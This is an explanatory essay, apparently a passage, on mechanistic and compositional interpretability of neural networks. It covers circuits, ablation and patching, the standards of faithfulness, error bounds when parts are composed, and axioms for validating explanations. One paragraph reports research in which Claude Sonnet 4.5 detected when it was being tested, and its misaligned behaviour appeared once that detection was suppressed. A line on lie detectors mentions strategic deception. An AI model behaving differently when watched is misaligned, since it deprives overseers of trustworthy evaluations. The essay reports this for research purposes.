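# Compositional versus mechanistic interpretability: when an explanation of a neural network by its parts is formally sound

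## Explaining a neural network by its parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by finding parts inside it and working out what each part computes. Compositional interpretability is a more recent proposal about the conditions such an explanation must meet before anyone should accept it. Tull and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, developed it into a way of choosing between rival explanations.

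In both approaches, researchers study a computation that a training procedure found and nobody designed. They can read every number in the network, run it on any input and change any value partway through the calculation. Biologists have no comparable access to what they study. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, complete knowledge of these low-level facts does not amount to understanding how the network does its job.

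### What is inside a network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and turns it into another list through a series of layers. A basic layer multiplies the incoming numbers by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. Each unit that produces one of these outputs is a neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce on the way to an answer, and they depend on the input.

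The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In each layer, two kinds of component add to these numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give other tokens and adds a weighted mix of information from them. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, then process each token's list separately. The list at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting values and everything the components have added so far, which makes transformers fairly convenient to break into parts. This convenience is limited because what each component adds depends on what earlier components added.

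A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept, such as a curve in an image or the colour blue in a sentence. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, so researchers often look for features in combinations of many neurons rather than in single neurons.

A circuit is a set of components or features, together with the connections between them, that jointly produces some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a standard example from a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model reads the sequence A B C A B and has to predict C, which requires a head from each layer. The head in the first layer writes some information about the previous token into each position, so the position holding C carries a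 trace of B. The head in the second layer, working from the final B, finds the position with that trace and raises the probability of C.

### Mechanistic interpretability and its neighbours

One older way to make a model's behaviour intelligible is to build a model that is transparent by design. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and a linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a patient reader can follow either from input to output. The model serves as its own explanation. However, this approach restricts which models one can build or how one can train them.

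Another approach, called post-hoc explanation, leaves the opaque model as it is and explains its outputs one at a time, after the fact. A saliency map, the usual example, measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The map can show that a classifier relied on an animal's ears, but not what the network did with that information. Worse, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some gradient-based methods produced attributions that did not depend on the model at all.

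According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers use post-hoc attribution to learn why a model made one particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. The review mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). A person would probably add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A list of the most influential inputs would hardly have revealed this method.

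Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc because it begins with a finished model, whereas Gauderis and colleagues place it between post-hoc explanation and transparent design. The label matters less than the two conditions that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic analysis: it must engage with the model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, meets only the first condition. It can establish that the activations contain information about the property, but the network might never use that information.

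### Decomposition, description and validation

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse-engineering of a network into three stages.

The first step is decomposition, in which the researcher divides the network into simpler parts. The neurons, attention heads and layers that engineers built it from are the obvious candidates, but they tend to make poor parts. Individual neurons and heads can be polysemantic, and some representations appear to spread over several layers. The most popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary item will correspond to a single feature.

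In the description stage, the researcher proposes what each part does. A description can cover what activates the part, what the part affects, or preferably both. The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate a part most strongly and look for what they share. This takes little work but can mislead badly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which human annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

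A description is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test in the validation stage. The basic test is whether it makes good predictions about the network, such as how active a part will be on new inputs or where the network will fail. A more demanding test is to build a replacement. Cammarata and colleagues tested their theory of how an image network detects curves by swapping the relevant parts for simple handmade ones. Researchers can also try their methods on a toy network with weights set by hand, where they already know the right answer.

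When a test fails, the researcher revises either the description or the decomposition. Researchers have often skipped this step. Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom work in the field, write that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions has been "regrettably" commonplace.

### Ablation and activation patching

The usual validation tests intervene on the network while it runs. In an ablation, the researcher removes a part's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and checks how much the behaviour suffers. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the activation with the value that the same part took on a different input. The same formula covers both:

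effect of a part = score on the normal run − score on the run with the part's activation replaced

The score is a number that measures the behaviour of interest. Suppose a model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris", and the score is its preference for "Paris" over "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves the activations, and inserts them one part at a time into the run about France. If inserting a part's activation moves the answer towards "Rome", that part carries information about which country the prompt is about.

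This is causal evidence, which a saliency map or probe alone cannot provide, but it has limits. Sharkey and colleagues note that comparing the France and Italy prompts picks out only what differs between them. Both prompts call for the name of a city, so a part that carries this fact has much the same value in both runs, and swapping it has no visible effect. Ablation can also push the network into a state it would never reach on ordinary inputs, where its behaviour may tell us little about how it normally works.

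Researchers apply the same tests to whole circuits. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. They attribute the difficulty largely to networks spreading a behaviour over redundant pathways.

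### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

An explanation of a neural network can be tested against two standards of faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. It has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as the degree to which the intermediate activations that an explanation predicts at each layer match the actual ones over a given distribution of data.

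An explanation can match a machine's outputs without describing the steps that produce them. For example, a machine might double its input and then add 1. Someone who has seen only its inputs and outputs could propose that it adds a half and then doubles, since both procedures turn x into 2x + 1.

| Input | Machine, after its first step | Explanation, after its first step | Final output of both |
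|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 11 |

The outputs agree for every input, because 2(x + ½) and 2x + 1 are the same function. Behavioural faithfulness is therefore perfect, and input-output testing cannot reveal a difference. But the intermediate values match only when the input is one half. The explanation fails by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition because it gives the wrong algorithm for the right function.

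If we ablate this machine's intermediate value by setting it to zero, the machine returns 1 while the explanation predicts 0, so ablation reveals the error. Suppose we instead patch, running the machine on 3 but inserting the intermediate value from its run on 5, which is 10. The machine then returns 11. The same swap in the explanation inserts 5.5, which also doubles to 11, so patching does not reveal the error. A defender of the explanation might say that there is no error, since halving the machine's intermediate value and adding a half always gives the explanation's. How much translation of this sort a standard should allow matters a good deal, and causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple algorithm describes a network, addresses this question directly.

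The steps a real network takes matter because nobody can check its output on every input. Two systems that agree on all the test cases may give different outputs on the next one if one uses a robust method and the other a shortcut. Someone who wants to alter the network also needs to know where each step happens. For the toy machine, there may be no reason to care about the steps if the outputs are always right.

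### The field in 2026 and the compositional proposal

Interpretability tools have developed much faster than agreement on what they establish. According to Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to about the middle of 2026, sparse autoencoders now extract millions of features from large models without human labelling, and automated pipelines propose circuits and describe features in plain language. Most circuit-finding methods still explain how a model produces one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace. Researchers also disagree about the goal. Some want tools for steering and monitoring models soon and accept partial understanding, while others insist on a complete causal account. Barez and colleagues add that the field has no standard way to evaluate its results, and that different methods report incompatible metrics even for the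 same behaviour.

The compositional approach responds to this by changing what counts as an explanation. In the three-stage picture, a researcher picks a decomposition and then describes and tests the parts. Gauderis and colleagues object that the first choice constrains everything after it, and that if the parts are badly chosen, even perfect descriptions of each one will not explain the whole. They therefore include the choice of parts, and how the parts combine, in the definition of an explanation. An explanation of the toy machine would have to name two parts, state that one feeds the other, and describe each ("doubles", "adds 1") well enough for a reader to rebuild what it computes, within some tolerance. Combining the rebuilt parts in the stated order must then reproduce the machine. The parts do not have to be layers, since the same computation can often be spread over more or fewer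 layers. Among the explanations that meet these conditions, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They call the aim of mechanistic interpretability sound, but propose a stricter standard for the same work because, they argue, mechanistic explanations have so far had no formal standard to meet.

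## The charge that mechanistic explanations lack a formal standard

Gauderis and colleagues argue that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine mechanistic explanations.

To verify an explanation, researchers need a condition that it could fail to meet. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head "handles names", and ablating the head makes the model 10% worse at completing names. The claim is not precise enough to determine whether this result confirms it, and a colleague could reasonably conclude that the head merely helps with names, among other things. Gauderis and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers rarely specify their goal, so it is unclear what would count as a valid explanation.

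Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though each explanation looked valid. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to argue that without criteria for choosing between explanations, researchers must either suspend judgement or rely on personal preference.

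Combining explanations of a network's parts requires rules for how they fit together. Suppose one team describes the output of an attention head as "the previous token", and another describes the input of the next MLP as a mixture of forty dictionary items. Both descriptions may be accurate, but nobody can combine them until someone translates one vocabulary into the other.

The last premise is that mechanistic practice meets none of these requirements. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) makes a related complaint, that researchers have mostly defined a mechanistic interpretation in an "ad-hoc manner". It cites the analysis of a modular-addition network by Nanda and colleagues, who compared individual components with their descriptions and replaced components one at a time, but did not check whether small errors build up when the described steps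 run in sequence. The paper therefore proposes axioms that cover both the single steps and the accumulated result.

### Whether the standard is missing or disputed

Formal accounts of mechanistic explanation already exist, so the charge is too strong if taken literally. Palumbo and colleagues name two, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, and regard both as complementary to their own. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace the activations that should not matter if their hypothesis is right, and check whether the network still behaves the same way. More recent formal work includes *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which comes with formalizations in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

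Researchers who study circuits have exact criteria too. Let F be the score for a behaviour, M the whole model and C the proposed circuit. The circuit is complete if removing any set of components K from both the circuit and the model leaves them with similar scores:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K inside C.

A circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is at least one set K of components such that removing v along with K gives a substantially different score from removing K alone.

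*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the charge more accurately. It notes in a footnote that the mechanistic interpretability community does not yet *share* a formal definition of a mechanistic description, and refers the reader to the work of Geiger and colleagues on causal abstraction. Gauderis and colleagues themselves call causal abstraction rigorous for testing a hypothesis, but object that someone must first supply the high-level explanation and the range of decompositions to search. The defensible version of the charge is therefore that the field has several standards but has not agreed on one, and that the best-known standard applies only after the researcher has made some of the most important choices.

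Laboratories that adopt different tests can publish opposite verdicts on the same explanation. For the machine that doubles its input and adds 1, the explanation "add a half, then double" passes a patching test and fails an ablation test. Criteria within a single set can also conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit cannot always be faithful, complete and minimal at once, and the formulas do not determine which requirement a researcher should relax.

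*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the definition of causal abstraction for giving only a yes-or-no answer, when explanations vary in quality and completeness. An exact test cannot rank two explanations that both fail it, and most explanations of a large network will probably fail. This objection applies more to the definition than to practice, since researchers who use causal abstraction usually report a graded score.

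The premise about comparison also needs qualifying, because an explanation that is both more accurate and shorter than its rival is better without any common scale for accuracy and length. Researchers need such a scale only when one explanation is more accurate and the other is shorter, which is likely to be the usual case.

### Whether other sciences manage without one

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace mechanistic interpretability to a tradition of mechanistic explanation in the philosophy of science, which neuroscientists and cognitive scientists already draw on. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal by silencing groups of cells and watching what changes, without first defining "mechanism" formally. One can fairly ask why people who study neural networks should need a formal definition.

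One answer is that intervention can mislead researchers who misidentify the parts. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods, including lesion experiments, to a microprocessor. Engineers understand such a chip completely, but the methods did not reveal how it was organised.

Another answer is that neural networks are unusually suited to formal treatment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because it applies the empirical methods of natural science to mathematical objects. Researchers can read and change every value in a network, so they can often measure the exact error of each step in an explanation. This shows that a formal standard is achievable, but not that the field needs one.

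In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) instead propose that philosophers become lasting partners in clarifying the field's concepts and refining its methods. Clearer concepts would help with cases like the head that "handles names", where the problem is mostly the wording, but they would not by themselves determine how to weigh accuracy against length.

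### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, agree that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods. But they would judge interpretability by how far its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, a criterion that has little to do with formal structure.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team took a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering, partly because the results were disappointing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a problem it expects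 to face with future models.

In their leading example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at detecting when it was being tested. Without anything close to a full explanation of the model, researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection from its activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

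The DeepMind team also reviews its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, which it had judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few active features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell from a smaller, still non-zero error what the autoencoders would be useful for. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved largely false.

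This experience is a problem for Gauderis and colleagues, whose standard also uses an error tolerance. Knowing that an explanation is within some distance of the truth is of little use if nobody knows what effect an error of that size has. They let the interpreter choose how to measure the distance, who could therefore pick a measure that tracks performance on a task. But the formal standard would then include a judgement about usefulness.

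The pragmatic position still faces a question about mechanism. In the Sonnet case, the researchers need to know that the model behaved worse because their intervention removed its detection of tests, not because the intervention disturbed the model in some other way. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty, and the 8% figure alone is not enough to resolve it. The team also concedes that researchers can overfit to a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

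Others still defend the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model's computations, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* sets out. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he compares understanding a model to using a proper debugger instead of printing a few values at a time and guessing. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

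Gao admits that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of full understanding, but he does not think this holds the field back. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available metrics, so researchers can make measurable progress on weaker ones for some time. A circuit that researchers found in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is inexact because the team trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret.

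A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could keep all the details of a large model in mind. The commenter added that if the goal is reduced to finding explanations that are more robust than the alternatives, it is hard to see why it should be called ambitious. On the other side, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* observed that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

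The pragmatic reply works well against the claim that interpretability is useless until someone formalises it, but less well when people want to rule something out, such as a hidden mechanism that no current task triggers. They then need to know how much of the network an explanation covers and how wrong it could be.

### Five meanings of "formally sound"

Part of the disagreement arises because "sound" can mean at least five things. The machine that computes 2x + 1 by doubling x and then adding 1 illustrates the differences.

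| Meaning | In the case of the machine | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is well defined | "The first step outputs 2x" could be false; "the first step deals with scale" is too vague to test | Everyone, although the DeepMind team asks only for testable predictions |
| The parts and the whole agree | Doubling and then adding 1 does give 2x + 1 | Gauderis and colleagues; Palumbo and colleagues |
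| The errors have a known limit | If the first step is off by at most 0.1 and the second is exact, the output is off by at most 0.1 | Gauderis and colleagues; Palumbo and colleagues |
| Only one explanation fits | False if we look only at outputs, since adding a half and then doubling gives the same ones | None of these groups as a strict condition |
| A proof covers every input | Algebra shows that the outputs match for every x | Researchers who work on compact proofs |

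As an account of the machine's outputs, the rival explanation, "add a half, then double", has all four of the other properties, so uniqueness does not follow from them.

Gauderis and colleagues limit the distance between each component and a reader's reconstruction of it, whereas Palumbo and colleagues limit how often the explanation and the network disagree on inputs drawn from some distribution. Even with a failure rate of 1%, the failures could be severe, and an average distance can be small despite a few large errors. Palumbo and colleagues consider exact agreement on every input much too strict a requirement in practice, so they estimate the failure rate from test inputs and report a confidence interval.

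Gauderis and colleagues prove a guarantee about the length of explanations, not about the network's behaviour on new inputs. They do not promise a unique explanation, because the shortest one depends on the code and tolerance that the user picks, and two explanations could tie for shortest.

Compact proofs come closest to the last meaning in the table. Gross and colleagues use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, whereas other researchers would estimate the accuracy from samples.

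Gao asks for evidence that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, judged by metrics that become stricter over time. This standard is less formal than any of those above.

### The conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosophy of science to ask what kind of explanation mechanistic interpretability researchers are looking for. In their view, an explanation belongs to the field only if it meets four conditions.

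The explanation must be model-level, meaning it must concern the neural network and not the software around it. A chatbot also has a procedure for choosing words from the network's output, and perhaps a search tool, but an account of these would not qualify. The drawback is that people interact with whole systems, and an explanation of one network may reveal little about a system in which several models call one another.

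The explanation must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation gives a clear sequence of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

An explanation must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. Correlations, statements of purpose (such as "the heart is for pumping blood") and general laws don't do this. For example, the law "metals expand when heated" applies to a hot rod but doesn't describe how its atoms vibrate more and move apart.

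Finally, it must be falsifiable, so that some observation could count against it.

These conditions exclude many explanations but still admit some useless ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the "straightforward explanation" of a network's answer as the full record of the calculation behind it. The record is about the network, refers to real quantities, leaves no gap in the causal chain and makes testable claims. It is even a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But it is useless because it compresses nothing. A formal standard that checked only correctness would accept it, which is a strong reason for Gauderis and colleagues to include an explanation's length in theirs.

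### The virtues of a good explanation

To choose among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several traditions in the philosophy of science and give most of them a formula. In the table, E is the explanation, x the data the researcher had when devising it, xᵢ a single data point, x′ later data, and B the background theory.

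| Virtue | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data | P(x given E) |
| Descriptiveness | Fit to each data point on its own | sum of log P(xᵢ given E) |
| Co-explanation | Extra fit from linking the data points | log accuracy − descriptiveness |
| Precision | How narrow the predictions are, if the explanation is true | expected value of log P(x given E) |
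| Power | Precision about data points on their own | expected value of the sum of log P(xᵢ given E) |
| Unification | Extra precision from linking different observations | precision − power |
| Prior | Plausibility given existing theory | P(E given B) |
| Fruitfulness | Fit to data that nobody had at the time | P(x′ given E) |
| Consistency | Freedom from contradiction | E does not imply a contradiction |
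| Simplicity | Few entities, few bits to state, or a short program to generate it | a count or a length |
| Falsifiability | Testable predictions | none |
| Hard-to-varyness | No small edit improves the fit by more than it adds complexity | E is a local maximum of log accuracy − complexity |
| Nomologicity | Use of general laws about neural networks | none |

Co-explanation is perhaps the least familiar. Suppose two attention heads are active on the same half of all inputs and inactive on the rest. Under one explanation, the heads are unrelated, so the probability that both are active on an input is ½ × ½ = ¼. Under another, the same feature switches both on, so the probability is ½. The two explanations predict each head equally well on its own, but the second makes the joint observation twice as probable, so it has one more bit of co-explanation (the base-2 logarithm of 2).

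Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate hard-to-varyness with an example from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could swap in other gods or motives and make the same predictions. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be altered so freely, because every detail helps explain the seasons.

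Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness as the most important virtues for deciding between explanations. They give no formula for combining the virtues into a single score, and they accept that some conflict, as accuracy and simplicity often do. They also say that the field has not yet settled on a suitable measure of simplicity. Researchers can therefore use the virtues to argue for one explanation over another, but they can't always determine which is better.

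They then assess four methods. They grade how well each method takes each virtue into account on a three-level rubric, rather than calculating the formulas for particular explanations, so the grades are best read as informed judgements. The simplest method sorts inputs or activations into clusters and represents each cluster by a typical member. This is falsifiable, and researchers can make it as simple as they like by using fewer clusters, but it is usually inaccurate for a complex model and identifies no causal mechanism.

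Sparse autoencoders do better because researchers test them for accuracy and simplicity, including on new data, and because one dictionary must account for all the activations in a layer, which gives some co-explanation. But they are too easy to vary. Some dictionary items have little effect on what the network does later, so they act as free parameters, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification.

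Compact proofs are the best option, because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity and generally need a causal mechanism to produce an informative bound. However, nobody yet knows how to extend them to much larger models and still get useful results.

Circuits score well on falsifiability and accuracy, including accuracy under intervention, but poorly on co-explanation, unification and nomologicity. Researchers usually study one circuit for one task and pay much less attention to how smaller circuits combine into larger ones. They also seldom give extra credit when the explanations of two related tasks share components.

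## Whether accurate parts make an accurate whole

Researchers usually explain one component of a network at a time, so explaining the whole network requires combining those explanations. Gauderis and colleagues require that a reader can rebuild each component from its explanation to within a tolerance ε, and they write that rebuilding the components "necessarily recovers global behaviour". This is correct if ε is zero and the explanation covers every component, because each rebuilt component is then the same function as the original, and connecting the same functions in the same way gives the same network.

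If ε is above zero, whether accurate parts make an accurate whole depends on how later components change earlier errors. In the machine that doubles its input and then adds 1, an error of 0.1 in the first step stays at 0.1. In a machine that instead adds a half and then doubles, the same error grows to 0.2. An explanation could therefore be equally accurate about the parts of both machines but have twice the overall error for the second.

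### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose a network is a chain of n parts, f₁ to fₙ, which a reader rebuilds from the explanation as g₁ to gₙ. Suppose also that gᵢ and fᵢ differ by at most ε on any input, and that each part of the network maps inputs a distance r apart to outputs at most Kr apart.

Let eᵢ be the gap between the real chain and the rebuilt chain after i parts. If the real value entering part i is a and the rebuilt value is b, the triangle inequality gives

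distance(fᵢ(a), gᵢ(b)) ≤ distance(fᵢ(a), fᵢ(b)) + distance(fᵢ(b), gᵢ(b)).

The existing error contributes at most K × eᵢ₋₁ after stretching, and the new part adds at most ε, so eᵢ ≤ K × eᵢ₋₁ + ε. Both chains start from the same input, which means e₀ = 0. Applying the inequality n times gives

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1),

or simply nε when K is exactly 1.

| Stretch factor K | Limit on total error, 10 parts | Limit on total error, 20 parts |
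|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0ε | 2.0ε |
| 1 | 10ε | 20ε |
| 1.1 | 15.9ε | 57.3ε |
| 2 | 1,023ε | 1,048,575ε |

With K = 2 and ten parts, keeping the total error below 0.1 requires each part to be accurate to about 0.0001. This limit can't be improved under these assumptions, because some chains reach it. If every real part doubles its input and every rebuilt part doubles its input and then adds ε, the gap after ten parts is exactly 1,023ε. Most chains will have smaller errors, since errors can cancel and some parts shrink them. But each transformer layer adds the result of its computation to its input, so a layer whose own computation has stretch factor k can stretch distances by as much as 1 + k, which makes it unwise to assume that K is below 1.

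Some steps have no finite K. For example, if a language model always outputs the token with the highest score and the top two scores are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can switch the token. The bound still applies to the scores themselves. If each score is off by at most E, the token stays the same whenever the highest score leads the second highest by more than 2E.

The derivation also assumes that ε holds at b, a value that the rebuilt chain produces but the network itself might never produce. Gauderis and colleagues let the interpreter measure distance only over naturally occurring data. This is sensible, but after a few slightly wrong steps the rebuilt chain may give later parts inputs on which the error was never measured. The argument can be repaired by limiting the stretch of the rebuilt parts instead of the real ones, because ε then only has to hold on the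 network's own activations. In both versions, ε has to limit the largest error, not just the average.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff study the sparse networks that researchers train to stand in for a language model's dense layers. They use software verifiers to prove an upper limit on the gap between a layer's output and its stand-in's output for every input in some set. In GPT-2, the gap tends to be larger in later layers. To combine these results across layers, they need every possible output of one block to lie within the set of inputs verified for the next. They have not yet achieved this for a whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set is about five times too small. Even if they met this requirement, they would certify each stand-in only on states that the real model can reach. Replacing all the layers at once would still require knowing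 how much later layers can amplify earlier errors.

### Measures of error that do not add up

Gauderis and colleagues give the L2 norm (straight-line distance) and KL-divergence as examples of distances an interpreter might use. KL-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and researchers often use it to compare language models' next-token predictions. But it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the derivation above fails for it.

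Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an example with two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They simplify the model by removing the influence of one air conditioner, then simplify again by removing the other. When somebody turns both to their highest setting, the KL-divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52, though one would expect at most 0.61, the sum of the two steps. They also prove that two steps with arbitrarily small errors can produce an arbitrarily large combined error.

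The air conditioner example simplifies one model in successive steps, whereas a network's layers run one after another, but the choice of error measure matters in both cases. Rischel and Weichwald propose a different information-theoretic measure, for which the error of two combined steps never exceeds the sum of their separate errors. In the example, it gives errors of 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole.

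Under some definitions, the whole can have error even when its parts have none. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that a simplified causal model can have no error from X to Y or from Y to Z, yet have an error from X to Z. For example, let X and Y be separate fair coin flips. In the detailed model Z copies X, while in the simplified model Z is a third coin flip. Setting X has no effect on Y in either model, and setting Y leaves Z evenly split in both, so the models agree on each step. But setting X determines Z only in the detailed model, where X affects Z without going through Y. For Gauderis and colleagues' result to hold at zero error, researchers must therefore compare the components themselves, with all of their inputs, and include every connection between them.

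### Translating between activations and symbols

Palumbo and colleagues treat the accuracy of the parts and the accuracy of the whole as separate things to measure. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs without running them on every input. For example, an analyst might track only the sign of each number. Because a positive number times a negative one is negative, the analyst can show that certain programs never return a positive value, without knowing the actual values.

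In their setting, the network is the detailed program and the explanation is the simplified one, written in terms that people can understand and with as many steps as the network has parts. An abstraction map α turns the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, such as "this clause contains x₁". A concretisation map γ turns symbols into activations that the network can process. Researchers have to construct both maps separately for every part of every explanation.

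The axioms compare the two programs on inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution. Here tᵢ is part i of the network t, hᵢ is step i of the explanation, and t[1..i] is the first i parts run in order. For every i, each equation in the table must hold with probability at least 1 − ε.

| Axiom | Equation | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(t[1..i](x)) = h[1..i](α₀(x)) | Run the first i steps of both programs from the start and compare their states |
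| Component equivalence | αᵢ(t[1..i](x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t[1..i−1](x))) | Give step i of the explanation the network's true state, then compare the results of that step |
| Prefix replaceability | t(x) = t[i+1..n](γᵢ(h[1..i](α₀(x)))) | Use the explanation for the first i steps, let the network finish, and compare outputs |
| Component replaceability | t(x) = t[i+1..n](γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t[1..i−1](x))))) | Use the explanation for step i only, let the network do the rest, and compare outputs |

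The equivalence axioms concern internal states, and the replaceability axioms concern outputs. In the component versions, each step of the explanation starts from the network's own state, whereas in the prefix versions it starts from the result of the explanation's earlier steps, so any errors in those steps carry forward.

Researchers can easily check all four axioms by counting failures on unlabeled test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They also sketch two stricter axioms, under which a compiler could turn the explanation back into a network with the same architecture, or even the same weights, but leave these for future work.

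The results depend heavily on α and γ. A complex α could do computation that the explanation should describe, and the axioms don't limit its complexity. Causal abstraction has the same problem, although it has a counterpart only to α.

### From component errors to prefix errors

Suppose component equivalence holds with error ε₀ at every step. The explanation is certain to have the right state after step i + 1 if it had the right state after step i and step i + 1 is correct when it starts from the network's true state. Prefix equivalence can therefore fail at step i + 1 only if it had already failed at step i or the new step fails by itself. The probability that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

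prefix error after i steps ≤ iε₀.

If every step has an error of 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 steps and becomes uninformative. This worst case can occur if each of the 20 steps fails on a different twentieth of the inputs and no later step corrects the error. The explanation would then end in the wrong state on every input. If the failures are independent, the explanation is right with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which is still low.

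This bound has no stretch factor because a symbol is either right or wrong. For the same reason, the bound does not distinguish a slightly wrong state from a completely wrong one.

For the replaceability axioms, Palumbo and colleagues can derive a similar bound only by assuming that γ exactly reverses α and that every part of the network is invertible. Ordinary networks violate the second assumption whenever a layer replaces negative values with zero, because this erases the original values. In general, then, even if a researcher can safely replace each part by itself, replacing several in a row may not be safe.

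### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of two statements is true, such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, which gives at most 2⁵ = 32 assignments. The network had two layers, or blocks, and classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

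They describe the first block as a parser. In the attention patterns, the second variable of each clause attends mostly to itself and the variable before it, so its position holds information about the whole clause. They also calculate the worst case from the weights and find that, for any formula, most of the attention stays inside the clause, except in the first clause, where the rest goes to an opening bracket that carries no useful information.

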